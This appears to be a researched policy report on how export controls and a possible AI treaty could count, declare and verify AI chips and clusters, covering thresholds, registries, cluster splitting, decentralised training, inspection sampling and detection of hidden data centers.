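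BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), no longer in effect, mostly counted the combined performance of all the chips going to one recipient. An exporter could send a company up to 26.9 million points of Total Processing Performance (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Recipients in some trusted countries had to sign a certificate, but the exporter had to file it with BIS only if the recipient's total reached 253 million points (about 16,000 H100s).

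The same rule counted capacity by recipient, but for other purposes it counted capacity by cluster and individual items by facility. Exporters who gave advance notice of certain shipments to China had to state whether the chips were going into a cluster and, if so, the cluster's total performance when complete. Exporters who sent chips to factories or warehouses for processing or storage had to account for the number of items entering and leaving each facility, and update their records at least every six months.

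In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule with tiers that press reports described in numbers of chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises these reports. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs would have faced the lightest review. Larger purchases would have required approval before the buyer applied for a licence. For purchases of more than 200,000 by a single entity, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in the American AI sector.

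This draft counted GB300 GPUs, but its tiers also applied to other chips with equivalent computing power, so they in effect measured capacity. By Epoch's ratings, 1,000 GB300s equal about 2,500 H100s, and 200,000 equal about 500,000 H100s. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

| Measure | What officials counted | Main thresholds | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Capacity of one cluster | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 (16-bit) |
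| AI Diffusion Rule | Performance of all chips sent to one recipient | 26.9 million a year; 253 million in total | 1,700; 16,000 |
| 2026 Commerce draft | GB300 GPUs or equivalent capacity, by project or entity | 1,000; 200,000 | 2,500; 500,000 |

Other 2026 measures depend less on quantity. The January rule on exports to China and Macau applies to certain types of chip, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", and to less advanced models. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must score below 21,000 for processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to Fudan University, the conditions also include a 50% cap on sales. In guidance from May, the bureau reminded exporters that some licence requirements depend on where the recipient or its parent company is headquartered, regardless of where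 the chips are going.

Remote access complicates reporting further, because a customer can use chips without receiving them. A BIS rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Applying the rule requires knowing how much capacity each customer gets from a data center, which neither a chip list nor a cluster list would show unless it also named the tenants.

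Counting by recipient suits export control, where officials decide whether to trust a buyer, but it would work poorly for a treaty. A company that received 16,000 H100s might put them in one training cluster or spread them over 100 offices, and an inspector who knew only the total wouldn't know where to go.

### What a declaration gives away

For large companies, the paperwork would probably be less of a concern than revealing the information in it. Competitors may know little about each other's hardware. For example, Epoch estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from what it knew about one large Amazon project, then found from Amazon's own disclosures that its estimate was nearly 80% too high. A rival with access to a chip registry would have known the number. It could also have seen where and how quickly Amazon was installing the chips, and perhaps guessed when a customer would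 have enough capacity to train its next model.

The Commerce draft would have required much more than this. According to Fudan University, buyers of over 1,000 GPUs would have had to disclose their data center's purpose, their business model, their tenants and the architecture of their AI models. The article argues that a company that refused to name its customers would have struggled to get chips, while one that named them might have lost their trust. It also objects that American officials could have inspected servers and logs on foreign soil. These objections to the draft are fair, but a hardware declaration doesn't need to include business models or model architectures.

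Serial numbers give away information of their own. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a manufacturer numbers its products in order from 1, and someone sees k of them, of which the highest number is m, a good estimate of the total is

total ≈ m + m/k − 1

If serial numbers were sequential, someone who saw 50 chips with a highest number of 980,000 would estimate that the manufacturer had made about a million. Random identifiers would prevent this, and a registry could use them just as easily.

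Serial numbers can also show who broke the law. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 NVIDIA A100s and H100s into China in 2024. If China declared only the capacity of its clusters, it could include these chips without saying how it got them. If it had to list serial numbers, American investigators could look up the original buyers. Chinese owners might then hide the chips, making the declaration less complete. Drafters could offer an amnesty for past smuggling or agree not to use the registry for export enforcement, though American politicians might find either hard to accept.

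Locations matter most to governments, because in a war a list of the largest clusters would also be a list of targets. But declaring these sites would tell an enemy little that it couldn't find online, since Epoch already publishes the locations of many of them, using satellite images, permits and company documents.

A low threshold would expose more of the smaller military and intelligence sites. Three eight-H100 servers in a naval laboratory would exceed the MIRI threshold, so the state would have to give their location. At a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the state would not have to declare them. A chip registry with addresses would expose the laboratory even if it had only one server, and regular updates would show when it received more.

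### Totals and sealed records

A state could reduce these drawbacks by reporting only how many chips of each type are at each site, while the operator keeps the serial numbers on file for inspectors to see during a visit. This would hide each chip's history, but not the site's size or location. For sensitive sites, the state could report only a regional total. Scher and Thiergart note that chips able to prove their location remotely might reveal only the general area, which would let a verifier check regional totals without learning exact addresses. The verifier would then have to trust the state about which buildings to inspect, or negotiate access case by case.

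Sealed records protect against cheating better than files the operator could rewrite before a visit. The operator writes an entry for each chip, adds a long random number to it, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. It then pairs the codes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code is left, which it sends to the treaty body along with the site's total.

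When inspectors arrive, they choose a chip at random and read its identifier. The operator reveals the sealed entry for that chip, its random number and the intermediate codes needed to recalculate the final code. At a site with 10,000 chips, 14 intermediate codes are enough. If the result matches the code that the treaty body already holds, the entry was in the original declaration, so the operator can't have changed it after learning which chip the inspectors would pick. The inspectors learn nothing about the other 9,999 chips.

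Without the random numbers, anyone with a manufacturer's list of 20 million identifiers could hash them all on an ordinary computer and see which ones matched the sealed codes. But if two sites sealed an entry for the same chip, the random numbers would make the codes look unrelated, so the verifier couldn't discover the double counting without opening both records. The verifier also couldn't tell which of the chips leaving the factories were missing from every declaration.

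A treaty body could find duplicate and missing chips without seeing any serial numbers if each identifier were turned into a code using one secret key, so that the same chip always had the same code. However, anyone who obtained both the key and the manufacturers' lists could decode the whole registry. Rival governments would therefore have to agree on who held the key, perhaps dividing it so that no government could use it alone.

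## Splitting a cluster to stay below the threshold

Banks in the United States must report cash deposits above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $45,000 who wanted to avoid a report could deposit $9,000 on each of five days. To make this harder, the law requires a bank to add together deposits that it knows one person made on the same day. It also makes splitting deposits to avoid a report a crime, even if the customer earned the money honestly. The Internal Revenue Service used the criminal rule to seize legally earned money from innocent small businesses, until Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

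A capacity threshold for AI hardware gives owners an incentive to split their clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a similar tactic, "compute structuring", with the example of a developer who divides one training run among several cloud companies to avoid a limit on training compute. Under a treaty that covers only clusters, an owner could spread chips over several buildings and keep each group below the threshold.

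For a long time there was little point in doing so, because slow links between buildings would have left the chips idle.

### Training one model at several sites

Newer training methods need much less communication between sites because each site works alone and the sites combine their results only occasionally. According to Kryś and colleagues, these methods often reduce this traffic by a factor of as much as 500, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

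Kryś and colleagues distinguish between two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several sites. Google has already trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, as OpenAI has GPT-4.5, and companies have a reason to continue because it is difficult to get enough power in one place. In decentralised training, many people or companies contribute hardware and no central organisation coordinates them. A state can require an organisation with ten sites to declare them, but it may be unclear who should file a declaration when thousands of strangers contribute one machine each.

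*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest published training run over the ordinary internet. Participants who could join and leave freely trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center in 2023. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the run's computation at 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is nearly half of the MIRI draft's training limit, but about a thousandth of the computation in the largest runs known in 2025.

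Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in the run to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which together equal about 18 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, every participant would still have had to declare its hardware, so the run doesn't show that anyone could have avoided a declaration.

A smaller run is closer to what treaty drafters would worry about. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, above the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The reported speed and efficiency imply a combined capacity of roughly 40 H100-equivalents, although most of the machines must each have been far below 16.

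The run got 63% as much training per unit of capacity as an H100 data center would have. An organisation with the same losses would need about 1.6 times as much hardware to do the same work. This run was public, with an online dashboard, and secrecy would probably add further overhead.

Kryś and colleagues expect methods for training a model across several sites to weaken oversight, because more people could develop capable models and authorities would find it harder to detect a training run or shut it down. They still expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful, because the methods don't reduce the amount of computing a model needs. They also see benefits, such as training on private data that its owners don't want to send to an AI company. A treaty that banned all training across several sites would prevent these benefits.

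### When separate groups count as one

Suppose an owner has buildings in ten towns, with two eight-H100 servers in each. Each building is exactly at the MIRI threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so none exceeds it. On MIRI's assumptions, one building would take about two years to reach the draft's training limit, but all 160 chips together would take about 73 days, or somewhat longer allowing for losses from splitting.

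Suppose a university has ten laboratories in different buildings around a city. Each bought four H100s with its own grant. The laboratories share a fast university network but never train a model together.

A treaty could use any of four rules to decide whether the groups belong to one cluster. The table applies each rule separately, with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Groups count as one cluster if they | Must the owner declare? | Must the university declare? |
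|---|---|---|
| Are in the same building | No | No |
| Have fast links between them | Only if the links are fast | Probably |
| Work on the same task | Yes, once they do | No |
| Have the same owner or controller | Yes | Yes |

The same-building rule is the easiest to check. An inspector needs only an address and a chip count, and doesn't have to find out who owns the chips or what they are used for. The rule is also the easiest to avoid, since the owner only has to rent another building. Drafters could replace "building" with "campus", but this would still miss a cluster split across ten towns, and it would count a university's laboratories as one cluster if they were close together.

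A rule based on link speed gets both cases wrong. If each laboratory has a 10-gigabit connection, the university's links could easily add up to more than the MIRI draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second. The owner could stay below that limit by using ten ordinary one-gigabit connections. To apply the rule, a verifier would need to inspect network equipment and read contracts with telecommunications companies. These show how much data a link can carry, but not whether the owner uses it for training. The rule is still useful against an owner who wants to split a cluster without losing speed, because that requires fast links.

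The same-task rule gives the best answer in both cases, but it requires the most evidence. A verifier would have to show that chips in at least two buildings were contributing to the same model. If the chips are rented, cloud companies will have some of this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what they already record for billing and other business purposes, including chip type, hours of use, network layout and power consumption. Software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

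But each cloud company sees only its own customers. If ten companies each rented 16 H100s to the same developer, each would see a small customer. Kryś and colleagues think the amount of data a group of chips exchanges, and the internet addresses it exchanges data with, might reveal the connection, but they warn that this would be difficult unless the companies shared information.

If the owner runs the buildings privately, there may be no cloud company keeping records. The verifier would then need the owner's logs, staff testimony, or matching copies of a model at two sites. Internet traffic probably wouldn't be enough, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates traffic monitoring by internet providers as having very low effectiveness against both state and non-state evaders.

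The same-task rule also applies only once the groups start working together. Until then, the owner of the ten small groups has nothing to declare. If states update their declarations every 90 days, as in the MIRI draft, a shorter training run could start and finish between two updates.

If a rule counted computers working on a shared task as one cluster, drafters would have to limit it to AI work. Otherwise, it would also apply to the home computers of volunteers in Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, and Kryś and colleagues say it was the first computing pool to exceed 10^18 operations per second, the level at which Keep the Future Human would require reporting.

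The last option is to add up all the hardware with the same owner or controller, wherever it is. Baker and colleagues define large clusters this way. A verifier would need to know only who owned or controlled the chips, not what they were doing. Invoices, leases, electricity bills and company registers would help show this. If the owner had put each building in the name of a different company, investigators would have to trace who controlled the companies, as banks do when they suspect money laundering.

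"Controller" is better than "owner" here, because a developer can rent chips from ten companies without owning any. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to verify who owns a customer's business, who runs it and why it wants the chips. Customers could still split their orders among companies in different countries, so governments would need to compare the results of these checks.

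This rule would require the university to declare 40 chips that never work together. It would also cover a hospital group or a bank with one small AI server in each city. Baker and colleagues largely avoid this problem by setting their threshold in the thousands of chips, but then the owner with 160 H100s would have nothing to declare. A treaty could use two thresholds, for example by requiring a full entry for more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place and a short statement of the total from anyone who controls more than 100. The owner would then have to file the statement, but not the university.

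Decentralised training has so far usually had someone in a position similar to a controller's, though it might have no one. Avraham and colleagues describe a single service that admitted machines to their training run, and the company Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run. A treaty could make whoever runs such a service responsible for the declaration. This would stop working if developers achieved full decentralisation, which Kryś and colleagues describe as a stated goal that no training system had reached by 2025.

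### Combining the rules and banning splitting

Drafters can require a group of machines to meet several tests to count as a cluster, or only one. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 counted machines as a cluster only if they were in a single data center and had fast links, so an owner could avoid declaring by failing either test. The MIRI draft counts chips as a cluster if they meet any one of its location, link-speed and shared-work tests. An owner would have to fail all three to avoid declaring, but more innocent owners would have to declare, and the university might be one of them because of its network alone.

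The MIRI draft also forbids states to break up a cluster so that it no longer counts as one, much as criminal law forbids splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting. Small groups of chips can stay outside declared facilities only if nobody combines them into a cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training.

Proving that someone broke up a cluster to avoid a declaration requires evidence of their reasons. Messages between managers could provide it, and so could records showing that the chips left a single site shortly before the deadline. But an owner who bought ten pairs of servers separately never had a cluster to break up. The university might also buy 16 chips for a new laboratory instead of 24 to avoid the paperwork. That seems legitimate, and the bank seizures suggest that officials shouldn't treat it as proof of wrongdoing.

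### How nuclear and chemical treaties add up small amounts

Nuclear safeguards limit the total amount of material that a country can exempt. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state request exemptions for up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Other materials have separate limits, including ten tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium. A state cannot exempt more plutonium by dividing it among ten laboratories, because all of it counts towards the same kilogram. If someone stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again.

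The one-kilogram limit gives less weight to less dangerous material, much as H100-equivalents give less weight to slower chips. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the formula is

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²

A kilogram enriched to 5% therefore counts as only 12.5 grams, and a state could exempt up to 80 kilograms of it.

The state must request each exemption, so the agency knows about the material before it stops checking. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for stronger safeguards, states must also report each year how much material they have exempted under these limits, where it is and how they use it. An AI capacity threshold would normally exempt small groups of chips automatically, and nobody would know the total exempted.

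Under a looser IAEA arrangement of this kind, states with less nuclear material than the limits could sign a protocol that suspended most of their duties, including the first report on what they had. In 2005 the agency's board concluded that this was a weakness in the system and changed the standard text to require the report.

A national cap on exempt AI chips would be harder to set. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the nuclear cap is an eighth of a dangerous amount. Suppose drafters defined a dangerous number of chips as enough to reach the prohibited level of training within a year. Under the MIRI draft, that would be about 32 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, so a country could exempt only four. With a training limit of 10^27 operations, it could exempt about 4,000. A national cap seems practical only if the training limit is high,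 or if drafters accept a much smaller safety margin than in nuclear safeguards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, mostly adds up production by place. States must list every "plant site" that made more than 200 tonnes of certain ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. Plants belong to the same site if they are in the same locality and under one operational control. Ten plants that made 25 tonnes each would have to be listed if they formed one site, because their combined output was 250 tonnes, but not if the company had built them in ten different towns.

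This definition combines two of the rules for clusters, location and control. It would treat ten neighbouring buildings with one operator as a single site. It would probably count three servers run by three different companies in a shared data center separately, whereas the MIRI draft would add them together.

The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't always add up the production of separate plants on the same site. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large industrial uses but could also help someone make weapons, states must declare a site if any one plant there makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them. On a literal reading, a state would not have to declare a site with ten plants that each make 29 tonnes.

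The rules for the most dangerous chemicals, known as Schedule 1 and including sarin, also limit each state to a total of one tonne at any time. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes doesn't have to declare them. Making a tonne in a year would take more than 10,000 such laboratories, so the exemption does little to weaken the national limit. An AI treaty could also combine a small exemption for each owner with a national limit, but exempt chips would use up that limit much faster.

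### A threshold for memory as well as speed

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper by MIRI's Robi Rahman, finds that developers can evade thresholds based only on computing speed, at added cost. The finding comes from a simulation based on published experiments, most of them much smaller than the training runs it models. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially for the largest runs.

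The paper proposed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes that the MIRI draft now applies alongside its speed limit. By the paper's estimate, adding this limit would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a secret training run of 10^25 operations by roughly half. The limit would also make evasion easier to notice, but it wouldn't prevent it.

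According to the paper, the burden on other owners would be low. Research workstations with four to eight GPUs, standard servers with 640 gigabytes of memory and computers that render films would remain exempt. But the passage about this burden uses a limit of 4,000 gigabytes, more than three times the proposed figure. It also gives 17 AI chips as the smallest group that would usually have to register.

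At 1,280 gigabytes, the burden would be somewhat greater, since a single server with eight AMD MI300X chips exceeds the limit. Memory per chip has been increasing, so a fixed limit would cover groups of fewer and fewer chips. The limit might still affect few people, because such chips are expensive, but drafters should re-estimate the burden using current hardware.

### Whether only chip records close the gap

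A supporter of chip registries could argue that any cluster threshold gives owners a reason to split their clusters, and that only records of individual chips remove it. If a registry included owners, the 160 H100s would be listed under one name, however many buildings they were in. Splitting also wastes capacity, so an evader would need more chips than at a single site and would have to hide more of them from the registry. The May 2026 paper rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states.

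If the owner had used ten companies, the registry would show ten buyers with 16 H100s each. Banks look for similar patterns in deposits just below $10,000. Under the MIRI threshold, this pattern would be weak evidence of splitting, because 16 H100s are exactly two standard servers and many innocent customers would buy that number. Investigators could still check whether the ten buyers shared an address, a bank account or a director. If the registry listed only clusters, they wouldn't know the buyers existed.

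A rule that counts all hardware under the same controller together could also cover the ten buildings without listing serial numbers, provided that investigators could identify the controller. A registry wouldn't show that the chips were training one model, and it would miss older chips that had never been entered in it.

The main reply to the registry argument is that splitting a cluster is expensive and hard to hide. An evader has to buy, install, maintain and pay for equipment at many sites without attracting attention. The May 2026 paper points out that an operation with hundreds or thousands of sites needs a much larger workforce than one data center, and any worker could become an informant. The paper suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer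 similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

If each site has the same independent chance p of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one of n sites is exposed is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one is 5% for one site, 40% for ten and more than 99% for 100. Finding one site could lead them to the rest, but some training systems can continue after losing a site, so the paper recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network.

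The number of sites needed depends heavily on the treaty's limits. One site at the MIRI threshold, running at half its 16-bit speed, would need about four years to reach the draft's training limit, so four sites could reach it in one year if splitting wasted no capacity. Doing the same would take about 63 sites under *Keep the Future Human* and 630 under *A Narrow Path*. If each site had a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed would be about 19% for the MIRI draft, 96% for *Keep the Future Human* and almost 100% for *A Narrow Path*. The argument that splitting a cluster would expose it is much weaker for the MIRI draft, because a handful of people could look after four small sites.

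It is also weaker against governments. A state can choose loyal staff, threaten informants and keep its own police away, so the risks at its sites aren't independent. The May 2026 paper rates whistleblower programmes highly effective against private evaders but gives them a low rating against states. A hostile government could also falsify its part of a chip registry, but would find it harder to change the records of a foreign factory that sold it the chips.

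## What inspectors and satellites can count

An inspector at a data center with 10,000 accelerators can check a sample instead of every chip. Shavit proposes that she pick identifiers at random from the list of chips registered to the owner and ask to see those chips. The owner can't predict which ones she will pick, so he can't remove many without risking detection.

The inspector first checks that each chip's serial number matches the one she asked for. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, so she can read it through software as well as on the hardware. A match suggests that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. She then looks for signs of tampering, because most attacks on a chip's hardware cause damage that is very hard to hide. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site instead.

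Checking the chips on the list can't reveal chips that the owner never declared. Baker would therefore also have inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some chosen on the spot. If one of those identifiers isn't on the list, the site has undeclared hardware. Inspectors would also search rooms that supposedly contain no chips and compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. Some would stand at the exits to stop staff from moving chips out of a room before anyone had inspected it.

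### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the list are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − f, and the chance that n chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − f) is negative. When f is small, n is roughly 3/f. Baker uses the same formula, and Shavit has a longer version that allows for how often each chip records its activity.

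| Share of chips missing | Chips to examine | Missing chips if the total is 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 10,000 |

The sample size given by the formula doesn't depend on the total number of chips. If 5% are missing, checking 59 is enough at a site with 2,000 chips or one with 200,000. But a dangerous number of chips can be a tiny share of a large total. The world has roughly 20 million accelerators, and 0.05% of them is 10,000. If those were H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a little over a day. A diversion of 17 H100s would be just above the draft's cluster threshold, and inspectors would have to examine more than 3 million of the 20 million chips to find it.

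Examining 5,990 chips would require few inspectors and take up little computing time. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors could examine them all in a year, and 72 could do so every month. For comparison, he says the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, one round would use up less than 0.01% of a year's computing worldwide.

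Inspectors could also sample each country separately. If all 10,000 missing ones came from a country that had a million chips, they would be 1% of its total, and 299 checks there would probably reveal the loss. A worldwide sample is more useful when many owners each contribute a few chips to a secret project. Shavit suggests treating all owners as a single pool in that case.

The formula underestimates how many chips inspectors need to check if they can't always tell when one is missing. If an owner filled the empty slots with fakes and inspectors recognised only half of the fakes they checked, they would need to check 119 chips instead of 59 to detect a 5% loss.

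Inspectors would also have to investigate honest mistakes. If clerks had entered the wrong location for 0.1% of chips and another 0.05% had been diverted, a sample of 5,990 would include about six clerical errors and about three diverted chips.

### Sampling servers and reading power meters

An inspector who opens a server can check eight chips at once, but this doesn't always reduce the number of servers she has to visit. If the owner has removed whole servers, checking all eight slots in a server is no more informative than checking one, and she needs to visit 59 servers to detect a 5% loss. If the owner has instead taken one chip from each of many servers, a 5% loss leaves a gap in 40% of all servers, and six visits are enough. To detect a 0.05% loss, she would need to visit 5,990 servers if whole servers were removed and 748 if single chips were.

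The inspector won't know which method the owner used, so she has to plan for the larger number. She could draw chip identifiers one at a time and check the neighbouring chips whenever she has a server open.

A cluster entry that gives only total capacity lists no individual items for inspectors to sample. Inspectors could count all the chips in the building, or they could compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need, a method called power accounting by Scher and Thiergart. They warn that this is difficult if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

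Computing capacity per megawatt can differ greatly between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has a capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. One megawatt supports about 840 H100-equivalents now and would support about 2,290 then. A verifier who knew only the site's power use could be wrong about its capacity by a factor of nearly three.

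### Missiles with serial numbers

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, offers a precedent for these inspections. The two countries gave each long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, exchanged lists of them, and notified each other of changes. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and its inspectors could check identifiers against the lists. Baker cites a US statement that Russia had complied every year since the treaty took effect.

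New START shows that rival governments can accept a list of individual items and let each other's inspectors check it, even at nuclear bases. But each side could deploy only 700 missiles and bombers, while there are millions of accelerators. Satellites can see missile silos and submarine bases, so each country could look for undeclared weapons without relying on the other's list. They can't track an individual accelerator, which a technician can carry out of a building by hand.

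New START also shows that inspectors can lose access quickly. The United States and Russia suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI treaty would be more resilient if some checks could continue without foreign inspectors entering the country.

### Checking chips from a distance

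Avellar reviews several remote checks that American export officials could introduce within about a year. The table gives the report's ratings, with on-site inspections for comparison. "Novel" means that export officials don't yet use the method, although the technology or legal framework for it exists.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High |
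| Inspection through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | Novel | High |
| Location check using reply delay | Novel | High |

Weapons inspectors have used fixed cameras before. The IAEA keeps cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. The main new danger is that an owner could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. Avellar suggests using cameras that prove their identity cryptographically and placing each in view of at least one other. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the equipment, so anyone cheating would have to deceive several systems at once.

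In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor directs them. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, read out certain serial numbers, or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. Unpredictable requests make it hard to pass off a recording as live, although a good enough real-time fake might still fool the auditor. The method suits sites where nobody can install fixed cameras, and it could help resolve a suspicious result from another check.

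Under a return request, the owner sends the chip to an inspector, whereas usually the inspector goes to the chip. Avellar proposes that BIS choose serial numbers at random from a central registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would examine the chip and send it back. BIS would investigate if a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or didn't arrive. The offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, or a different chip with a copied serial number. Avellar suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

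This method would be less effective for a treaty. The short deadline makes it hard to smuggle a chip back from another country, but a government with a secret data center 200 kilometres from the declared one could easily fetch the chip in time. With some newer machines, the owner might also have to send a whole circuit board.

Unlike the other methods, location checks based on reply delay don't require the verifier to rely on a sample, because a computer can query every chip on the list. Avellar cites estimates of less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. Researchers have already made a basic version work on H100s. But an owner might defeat the check by taking over one of the network's servers. Unusually direct fibre links can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier has assumed ordinary internet speeds.

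Avellar recommends running delay checks continuously, using video for periodic confirmation, and sending inspectors to sites with high-risk exports or suspicious results.

### What gives away a hidden data center

All these checks begin with a declared chip or site. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well satellites, informants and other methods detect undeclared sites of different sizes. They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

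The reason is mainly cooling, which is the most distinctive external feature of a data center.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

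A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioning looks like the units on 43% of US commercial buildings.

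Koopmanschap and Barten support this with a test of a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that small sites are undetectable.

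The detection rate also doesn't show how many other buildings the program would wrongly flag. If it searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have 1,000 false leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

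The figure will also rise as chips become more efficient. At the ratio projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 megawatts would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records can also help identify data centers, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A foreign verifier would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generator might not appear in the utility's records.

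### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can confidently rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites of the larger size would be difficult to hide. They consider the evidence on concealment very uncertain.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible. The biggest obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need many hands-on repairs. A mine or underground cavity would make repairs easier. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because equipment could arrive in normal deliveries and workers could come and go without surprising anyone.

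A verifier can look inside a suspicious factory if the treaty allows inspections on demand. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a data center. They think inspectors would immediately recognise a large data center from the inside. Choosing which buildings to visit is harder, particularly if warehouses and supermarkets could also contain data centers.

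Finding a violation can also take time. Russia secretly developed a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia about five years after development began, two years before Russia finished testing the missile. A hidden AI cluster could finish its work much sooner. At half their 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 12 days to perform 10^25 operations and four months to perform 10^26.

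### Tracing chips to their owners

Sales records and company accounts can show who bought chips even when satellites can't find the building that houses them. According to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's capacity to the companies that own it.

Knowing who owns the hardware does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites containing only 15% of the world's capacity. By September 2026, the share was about 44%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. The satellite classifier reliably found sites as small as 10 megawatts.

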